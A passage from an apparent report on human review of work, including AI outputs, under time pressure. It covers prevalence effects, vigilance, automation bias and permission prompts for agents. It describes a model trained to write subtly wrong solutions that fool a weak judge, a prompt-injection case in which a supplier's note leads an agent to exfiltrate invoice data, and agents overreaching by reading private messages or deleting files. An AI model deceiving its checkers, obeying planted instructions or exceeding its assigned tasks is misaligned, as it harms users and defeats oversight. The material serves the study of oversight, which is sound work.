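The reward seems to matter more than the training. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. But the researchers didn't vary the time limits, so their results don't show how much longer the reviewers would have needed. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages may not carry over. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model, and it could also affect human authors who learn what their supervisor looks at.

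### Solutions written to be checked in 45 seconds

An author can also learn to make checking easier. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to answer school mathematics problems correctly. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions the model wrote before training.

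The researchers then tried a different method, in which a large model writes solutions and a much smaller one judges them. In one role, the large model is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the small model, and in the other, for wrong solutions that convince it. The small model then trains on both kinds to tell them apart, and the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the large model should have learned to write correct solutions that even a weak judge can follow.

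In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, each within 45 seconds and without a calculator or notepaper. Over the rounds of the model's training, they became more accurate and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end, they could judge the model's solutions as well as those from before training, although the model now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

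This is good evidence that how an author writes can change the minimum time a check needs to be useful. The result applies to short sums with clear answers, and to judges who saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The results also exclude four people whose verdicts were no better than guessing, so a typical group of reviewers might do slightly worse.

The model in its deceptive role produced flaws that were increasingly hard to spot. In one solution, which calculated how much paint a flat needed, the only mistake was dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. This raised the number of tins from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. In an early pilot, people became worse at judging such solutions over the rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues call that pilot potentially flawed. It used only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice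 or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Errors that more time does not reveal

A reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge may gain almost nothing from extra time. David Rein and colleagues (2023) tested people on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web, but they got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

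In the standard model for a choice between four answers, those scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 for the experts and 0.3 for the skilled outsiders. After half an hour with a search engine, the outsiders therefore had about the same sensitivity as novices who glance at a mammogram for half a second. Their speed-accuracy curve levels off near chance, so a rule that doubled their time would add little accuracy.

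The problem is smaller in everyday reviews than it was with these questions, because their writers wanted questions whose answers outsiders couldn't look up. Even the experts made mistakes, and recognised some of them afterwards. But Weber saw the same limit on a smaller scale. One of his harder arguments was a valid proof from a journal, and four of the eight mathematicians, none of whom specialised in number theory, couldn't confirm one of its claims. One called the proof "probably valid" and said he would need more time, and the other three gave no verdict.

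Recording "unable to judge" is more useful than forcing a choice. If those four had been required to approve or object, half of the verdicts on that proof would have been little better than guesses, and nobody could have distinguished them from the rest.

### Letting a machine check the steps

Software can check some arguments step by step. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. The author first has to write the proof in a formal language, which can take far longer than writing it for human readers. Once the proof assistant accepts the proof, the reviewer no longer needs to judge each step.

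The reviewer still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in words, and that the proof doesn't rely on assumptions nobody has agreed to. If the reviewer is 95% accurate on each check, the chance of at least one false objection to a sound proof falls from 64% to about 10%. The time saved is greatest for long proofs, because a 2,000-step proof may have a one-line conclusion.

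But a reviewer still has to read the formal statement carefully. Suppose an author claims a result for all prime numbers, but the formal version covers only primes greater than 2. The software will correctly accept a proof of the narrower statement. A reviewer who approves the proof because it passed, without comparing the two statements, has not checked the author's claim.

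## Experiments on rare errors and long sessions

Errors are much rarer in most working queues than in many of the experiments described so far, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of items that contain the target, which for a reviewer is the error base rate. People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

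### Looking for tools in artificial luggage

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, similar to the contents of an X-rayed bag. People could look at each picture for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

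In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults and simpler pictures of 3 to 18 separate objects (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). The table gives the results for the ten who could not correct their answers. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages with the standard model.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | Criterion (c) |
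|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled because people became less ready to say that a tool was there. Their sensitivity stayed the same. The bottom row is less certain than it looks, because it depends on about six false alarms in nearly 10,000 pictures. But *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of change, in criterion rather than sensitivity, as a consistent finding of this research.

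The change is also reasonable. Under the cost rule given earlier, a searcher who gives misses and false alarms the same relative weight throughout should raise the criterion by about 1.0 when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%. These people raised it by about 0.8. The expected rise is the same however bad a miss is, so an organisation that finds its reviewers too reluctant to object to rare errors may disagree with them about how bad a miss is.

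### Giving up sooner

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that prevalence changes both the criterion for calling an object a target and the quitting threshold, which determines how long people search before they answer that nothing is there. In terms of evidence accumulation, a second total builds up during the search, and the search ends when that total reaches the quitting threshold. If the threshold is lower, people stop sooner and leave more of the picture unexamined. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* fits this account, reporting that people look at fewer objects per picture as prevalence falls.

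Lijo's search formula can be used to estimate how much early quitting might have shortened searches. If people recognised every tool they looked at, a 7% miss rate would mean they searched for up to 2.7 times the average time needed to find a tool, and a 30% miss rate would mean they stopped after 1.2 times that average. Early quitting could therefore explain the whole 2005 result only if people shortened their unsuccessful searches by more than half. They probably shortened them by less, because they also became stricter in judging each object.

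Wolfe and Van Wert also tested whether people simply get into the habit of pressing the more common key quickly. They put a target in 98% of simulated bags. People gave more false alarms, but their frequent "present" answers became no faster, and their rare "absent" answers became much slower. In another experiment, prevalence rose and fell gradually over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not. If a reviewer starts quitting early, the logged times should therefore get shorter for approved files but stay the same for files that draw objections.

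### Misses that people notice a moment too late

Fleck and Mitroff gave their other ten participants a key that reversed the previous answer. At 2% prevalence, these participants at first missed 27% of the tools, but their corrections reduced the miss rate to 10%. Nobody had told them about their mistakes, so they must have noticed many of the tools just after answering. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were errors of action, made by people who had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key too soon.

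If so, the criterion in the table partly reflects hasty key presses, since signal detection theory doesn't distinguish a wrong key press from a strict standard of evidence. But the experiment was too small to rule out a remaining effect of prevalence. Even after corrections, the miss rate was 4% at 50% prevalence and 10% at 2%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the chance to correct an answer did not remove the effect. Hasty key presses are also unlikely to explain errors in slower work, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. An undo button is still sensible in any system where people approve things every few seconds, as airport baggage screeners do.

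### Planted cancers in an ordinary clinic

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms with false names into the screening queue of an American hospital. Half showed a cancer that later tests had confirmed, and half came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The added cases raised the share of cancers in the queue from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported spotting one. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

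| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.8 |

Radiologists in the clinic missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the evidence of cancer was visible in the images. The calculated d′ values suggest that radiologists in the clinic may also have been worse at telling cancer from normal tissue, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

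Apart from prevalence, the laboratory readers' situation differed because they knew that they were in an experiment and that nothing they reported would affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the readers less careful, which would have reduced the effect the study found. The researchers could not avoid this difference by raising prevalence in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half the patients in a real screening queue had cancer.

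Airport screeners show the same pattern. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues gave new screeners five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at detecting weapons in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

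A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a reviewer who often catches wrong dates could still miss a forged signature if forgeries are very rare.

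### Feedback and what people expect

People seem to respond to how rare they believe errors are. In experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, people became more reluctant to report road hazards and abnormal blood cells when these became rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. People learn from feedback that "nothing there" is nearly always right. Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without feedback, but they had told people in advance how rare the tools they were searching for would be. A machine's reputation for accuracy can also lead people to expect few errors, which gives its drafts the head start described earlier.

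When people sort single items into categories without feedback, the opposite can happen. As one category becomes rare, they start to include doubtful cases they would previously have left out. A reviewer who never learns the outcome of an objection could therefore drift towards objecting to trivial faults, although search experiments have not reliably produced this shift.

### Mackworth's clock

Long sessions cause misses too. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step, in sessions that could last more than two hours. Detection fell clearly after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

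Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a long dispute about whether sensitivity (d′) falls over time. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. Parasuraman later proposed that sensitivity falls only when signals come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard in memory. In his experiment, d′ fell when people listened for a slightly louder tone among 30 tones a minute, but not at 15 a minute or when they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. The criterion became stricter in every condition.

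In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. But Thomson and colleagues argued that many such results are artefacts. If people already make almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can only reduce hits, which lowers the calculated sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues had people look for names of four-legged animals and added names of other creatures to tempt them into false alarms. When the analysis compared only these two kinds of word, the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

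Lapses of attention can similarly make a reviewer appear to lose sensitivity. Suppose the reference reviewer stops paying attention to half the files and approves them. The hit rate falls from 60% to 30% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, so d′ drops from 1.5 to 1.1 and the criterion rises from 0.5 to 1.1. Yet the reviewer is as good as ever on the files they read. Klein and Feltmate report that when researchers allowed for lapses in one large set of data, the lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. They still think it unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never falls in any kind of task.

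Lapses may also contribute to the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for common or rare targets, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

The clock experiments are only a rough guide to file review. A double step lasts a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it, whereas a file stays open until the reviewer moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. A tired reviewer can reread a page but may not bother to. Software permission prompts fall between the two, since they wait for an answer but people can dismiss many in a row very quickly.

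### What the remedies did

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and making people answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found more rare targets only when the researchers inserted short bursts of common targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as we would expect if they mainly lowered the criterion for reporting a target.

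Slowing people down has produced mixed results. When Wolfe's team gave people "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, they still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have waited before starting to search, or that monitoring their speed distracted them. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. A minimum viewing time can stop a reviewer from answering too soon, but the reviewer can still spend that time waiting instead of reviewing.

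Planting errors raises the prevalence directly. In a queue of 1,000 files with 20 real errors, adding 89 files with planted errors would raise the error rate from 2% to 10%. If reviewers missed errors at the same rates as the people in Fleck and Mitroff's table, they would miss about four of the real errors instead of six. At six minutes per file, reading the planted files would take about nine hours, or 3.7 hours for each extra real error caught. That is less than the 9.8 hours saved by catching an error in the earlier example, but it excludes the work of preparing the planted files and removing them afterwards.

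Tests have not settled whether planted targets help people catch rare ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* proposes them as a remedy, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted targets are also useful for measuring the hit rate, as in the clinic that Evans and colleagues studied, but each radiologist there saw only about seven or eight planted cases, too few to judge anyone individually.

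Caruso and colleagues note that when researchers exaggerated how many cancers people were missing in a mammogram search, those people became too ready to report cancer. Rewards may be safer than misleading feedback. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more of the rare targets when those targets earned them more, although prevalence still mattered more than reward.

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining performance in long sessions. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline but took up about a tenth of the working time.

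### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

When a machine becomes more accurate, its reviewer has fewer errors to find and is likely to miss a larger share of them. Suppose a machine improves until it gets 2% of its drafts wrong instead of 10%, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 19% to 31%, as in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. In every 1,000 drafts, the reviewer used to miss 19 of 100 errors and now misses about 6 of 20. Errors in the finished work fall by about two-thirds, less than the four-fifths drop in the machine's own errors. If the reviewer stopped reading the drafts, 20 errors would get through, one more than got through with review before the machine improved.

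The agreement rate would barely show the reviewer's decline. It would rise from about 92% to 98.6%, but it would have reached 98.2% even if the reviewer had stayed just as alert. Only planted errors or a full audit could reliably distinguish the two cases.

The organisation could ask the reviewer to object as readily as before. In this example, that would catch about two more errors per 1,000 drafts and add about two false alarms, because the reviewer's sensitivity is very high. The tradeoff is much worse for mammograms. If radiologists in the clinic had the same hit and false-alarm rates as the laboratory readers, and 3 women in 1,000 had cancer, they would recall about 130 more healthy women for each extra cancer they found.

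## Experiments on people checking a machine's recommendation under time limits

In most of the experiments so far, people had to reach a verdict from the item alone. A reviewer who can also see a machine's answer can save time by simply accepting it. In some experiments, people accepted more bad advice when they had less time. But looking longer helps only if the reviewer can recognise the machine's mistakes. In one task, people would have done better by accepting every recommendation without looking.

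### How the machine's answer changes the check

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. One common explanation is that they start from that answer, adjust it as they think of reasons against it, and stop once the result seems plausible. Automation bias is a broader term for following an automated system's recommendation without checking it enough. A reviewer may also defer to the machine deliberately, which can be the best choice, as the account of trust as a head start showed.

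*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) describes anchoring with a modified rule for updating odds. The reviewer raises the odds from the machine's verdict to a power, β, then multiplies the result by the odds from the evidence in the file. The correct weight is β = 1, and an anchored reviewer has a higher β.

Suppose a machine is right 85% of the time, or odds of about 5.7 to 1. A reviewer with β = 1 and no prior opinion overrules the machine when the evidence in the file favours the other answer by more than 5.7 to 1. With β = 2, the evidence has to favour it by more than 32 to 1. Evidence that strong usually takes longer to gather, so under the same deadline an anchored reviewer (β = 2) will approve errors that a reviewer with β = 1 would catch.

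### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time weakens anchoring by asking 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases with feedback, the workers judged 36 cases with a machine's prediction shown. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction in eight of these cases, all of medium difficulty, so that workers had a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and workers could not move on early.

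People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had. If those rejections count as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 to 1.7, so the extra time seems to have made people better at telling reversed predictions from the others, not just more willing to object. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 27 percentage points for 15 extra seconds. Only 15 of the 47 people said they frequently used all the time available.

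The planted errors were probably easier to catch than the machine's own. The published figures imply that seven of the other 28 predictions were also wrong. People rejected only about three of those 28, so they caught at most 40% of the machine's own errors, even with the longest delay. An organisation that plants obvious errors in a review queue may overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

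The researchers also told people that the machine was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions in the test were right. Anyone who believed the higher figure had good reason to defer to it. The experiment therefore can't distinguish anchoring from misplaced trust, although extra time could help with either.

### Checking luggage and faces

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* compared people who searched X-ray images under low and high time pressure, with and without an automatic aid. Accuracy was 90.4% under low pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Under high pressure, the miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher and the false-alarm rate 4.0 points higher, so sensitivity must have fallen, from a d′ of about 2.7 to 2.0. People were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

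In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) separated people's own judgment from the machine's influence. They asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and people gave a first answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and answered again, without another look at the faces. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

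| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Pairs on which people switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The extra eight seconds raised the accuracy of first answers by about five points but of final answers by only about two, because seeing the machine's verdict made up for much of the lost viewing time. People switched to the machine's answer more often after a short look, mainly because they were wrong more often and so disagreed with it more often. More time did little to reduce deference, since people who disagreed with the machine switched about half the time after a 2-second look and only slightly less often after a 10-second one.

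Switching corrected far more answers than it spoiled (1,513 against 138), mostly because the machine was rarely wrong. When it contradicted people's answers, they followed it about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched most often when their first answer had been a guess.

On pairs the machine got wrong, its verdict reduced the share of correct answers by 44% after a 2-second look and 31% after a 10-second look. More time may help people resist bad advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. The machine made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

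### When looking makes the result worse

Hua and colleagues' participants averaged 78.9% correct, but would have scored 92.3% by accepting every verdict from the machine. Many other experiments have this pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding as "worse on average than either alone", which is a much stronger claim. In the face-matching task, the pair did worse than the machine alone but much better than the person alone.

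Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how well people could have combined their own answers with the machine's verdicts. After ten seconds, their first answers had a d′ of about 0.9. The odds that the machine's verdict was correct were 12 to 1, and someone with a d′ of 0.9 rarely sees evidence strong enough to outweigh that. A person who weighed everything perfectly would have corrected only about 1% of the machine's errors and overruled almost as many correct verdicts, so even the best possible review would have been hardly better than approving every verdict by default.

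People's first answers were better than chance after two seconds, so the minimum informative time for this task is at most two seconds. But viewing times of up to ten seconds were not useful, because people learned nothing in that time that was strong enough to justify overruling the machine.

The result depends on the reviewer and on what the machine shows. Most of the participants probably had no professional experience of matching faces, and trained facial examiners do reliably better. The machine also gave only a yes-or-no verdict. If it had shown how similar it rated the faces, people could have limited their objections to the doubtful pairs. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which a formula combining the independent judgments of people and algorithms was more accurate than either alone.

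### Answering before the machine does

If seeing the machine's answer biases a reviewer, an organisation could hide it until the reviewer has answered. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The machine recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored one point and an acceptable one scored half a point, so the machine alone would have scored about 70%.

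In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that recommended spending at most 60 seconds on each puzzle, plus another 20 seconds to reconsider their answer after seeing the machine's. The timer turned red when time ran out, but people could continue.

| What people saw | Timer | Time per puzzle | Average score | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 86 s | 66% | n/a |
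| No advice | Yes | 44 s | 51% | n/a |
| Advice first | No | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

When people saw the machine's advice first, the timer nearly halved the time they took and increased the share of bad advice (wrong or inferior recommendations) they followed from 41% to 59%. Yet their score fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people who had no advice, because following good advice saved them time. An organisation that measured only the average score might not notice how much less often its reviewers were rejecting bad advice.

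With the timer on, answering first reduced the share of bad advice that people followed from 59% to 44%, but added 14 seconds per puzzle. The average score rose by two points, which was not statistically significant. It would have risen by about 4.5 points if people had replaced all the extra bad advice they rejected with the best answer. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often people rejected good advice, so people may have followed less bad advice partly because they were more willing to reject any advice.

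Checking also raised scores slowly. People spent roughly 15 to 18 minutes for each point they added to the machine's own score, with or without the timer and whether they or the machine answered first. Hiding the machine's answer changed which errors got through more than it changed the time spent per point gained.

Answering first seems to help some people more than others. On hard puzzles with the timer on, it raised scores from 55% to 70% among the half of participants who followed bad advice most, but it mainly slowed the others down. Participants who followed bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to keep following it. The difference between the groups was an exploratory result, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, an organisation could reserve the slower procedure for reviewers who often accept planted errors.

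An earlier experiment tested each of 159 people with and without a timer. They followed bad advice 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, a small difference that could be due to chance. But people who had the timer first kept working fast after it was removed. If the same happens at work, reviewers who hurry through a busy period may keep hurrying when things are quieter.

Reviewers who answer before seeing the machine's recommendation can also anchor on their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues that separately shortened the time before the first answer and the time for revising it. Less time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the machine, while less time to revise usually reduced it. A hurried reviewer may keep the first answer even when it is wrong and the machine is right.

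A recorded first answer also lets an organisation measure what its reviewers know without the machine's help. In the face-matching experiment, people's d′ was about 0.8 before they saw the machine's verdict and 1.6 afterwards. Someone who saw only the final answers would credit the reviewers with skill that came mostly from the machine.

### Court files with the evidence marked

An assistant can help more with a long file than with a pair of photographs, because the reviewer spends much of the time finding the relevant passage. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that review default judgments, which plaintiffs can obtain when a defendant fails to respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests a year. The court's attorneys spend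 an estimated four minutes on each case file, which averages about 55 pages, or less than five seconds per page.

The assistant recommends whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements and links the recommendation to quotations or tables in the original file. Software checks that the quoted text appears in that file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had some review cases with the assistant and others without it. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case. There were 204 case reviews in each group.

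Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 26% less time on each, about 37 seconds instead of 49. All seven requirements took them roughly 4.3 minutes per case instead of 5.8. The next table shows how the groups handled three kinds of defect. A false alarm here is an objection to a case without that kind of defect.

| What the defect should lead to | Reviews with the defect | Hit rate, without and with the assistant | False-alarm rate, without and with | d′, without and with |
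|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the request | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% | 1.5, 2.2 |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% | 1.8, 2.9 |
| Correction by the plaintiff | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% | 1.6, 2.1 |

In two of the rows, students with the assistant caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms. A change of criterion alone cannot produce both, so the assistant seems to have raised their sensitivity. But there were few defects, and in the first and third rows the higher hit rate comes from a single extra case. The software also marked any requirement a student had not reached after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have made the slower, unassisted group look worse at catching defects.

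The experiment compared having the assistant with having none, so it doesn't show how much the quotations contributed. The time savings suggest that the quotations helped students find information. Students saved 30–34% of their time on four requirements that involved searching pages for specific facts, but only 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

The assistant alone would have been right on about 92.7% of the requirements, compared with 88.4% for students alone and 93.7% for students using it. The students' review added about one percentage point to the machine's accuracy, or one net correction for every 14 cases, which took about an hour to review. The gain over the assistant was not statistically significant. If it is real, though, an hour is a short time to spend correcting a mistake that could lead to someone losing part of their wages.

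The students were also stricter than the court. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six that the court should have rejected for defects but had not. An assistant might help the court's staff more than it helped the students, because staff have less time and catch a smaller share of defects without one. Staff might also accept its mistakes more readily.

### The record of an agent's work

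An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms, and usually leaves a record of its steps with screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a new display of this record helps people decide whether the agent's answer is right. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked each requirement the agent reported as met.

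Twelve employees of a technology firm each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with a plain record. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per answer, although nobody enforced the limit.

People took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the plain record. They made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77%) with the new display and 35 (73%) with the plain record. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole difference in accuracy came from two false alarms with the plain record and none with the new display. Two false alarms are too few to establish a gain in sensitivity.

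When people missed an error, they rated their confidence 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. A more confident reviewer is less likely to ask for a second opinion. Because 12 people took part, all these differences are uncertain, including the time saved.

The source of the evidence may explain why this display helped less than the court assistant. In the court files, a quotation led to a document that the machine had not written. The green ticks repeated the agent's own conclusions, so a requirement that the agent wrongly counted as met also got a tick. In one of the researchers' earlier tests, an agent's record listed three items as added to a food order. The participant believed the record, but the browser showed only two.

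### Prompts that ask permission to act

Some agents stop and ask for approval before they send a message, spend money or delete a file. The request may look harmless because the reason to refuse it arose several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so spending more time on the approval prompt would not reveal the problem.

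The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions. There was no strict deadline, so the response times show how long people chose to take.

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
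| The exact details of the action as well | 23.4 s | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 s | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 33.2 s | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Fuller prompts made people both better at recognising forbidden actions and readier to object. If people had only become readier to object, the hit rate would have risen from 45% to about 57% as false alarms rose from 8% to 14%. It rose to 76%, so more than half of the improvement came from better recognition.

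The last two prompts contained the same facts, but the final one joined them in a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and linked it to the relevant events. People decided about five seconds faster with the final prompt. They also approved fewer forbidden actions, but that difference could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each of these two prompts.

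Forbidden actions would be far rarer in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 requests were for forbidden actions and people kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the fullest prompt would stop about three more forbidden actions than the shortest one. It would also block about 58 more legitimate actions and take an extra 4.7 hours to read, or about an hour and a half for each additional forbidden action stopped. The earlier results on rare errors suggest that the hit rate would fall.

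People approve many actions they did not ask for, even when the problem is visible in the prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, and 7 of them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

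In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40%) and 94% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Their d′ was as high as with the best prompt in the previous experiment, which took about four times as long. But the comparison isn't fair, because Yan's participants could recognise overreach from the action alone, without tracing it through earlier steps.

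Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, but people may have welcomed some of these actions. For example, 88% of the time they approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. The remaining approvals include the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, which 12 of 34 people allowed.

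Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In a second group, a language model approved 8 of the required actions itself and asked people about the other 10, including all the overreaching ones. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt but approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, and mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The 67% is harder to compare with the other results because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

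## What approval records can and cannot show about review

Planting errors to test reviewers takes work, so most organisations judge them from a log of who approved what and when, usually summarised as an agreement rate. A careful reviewer of good work approves nearly everything, so a high rate does not show that nobody is checking, though people often read it that way.

### One number and three unknowns

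Let q be the error base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Wrong items that draw an objection make up qH of the queue, and right items that draw one make up (1 − q)F. The reviewer approves the rest, so

agreement rate = 1 − [qH + (1 − q)F]

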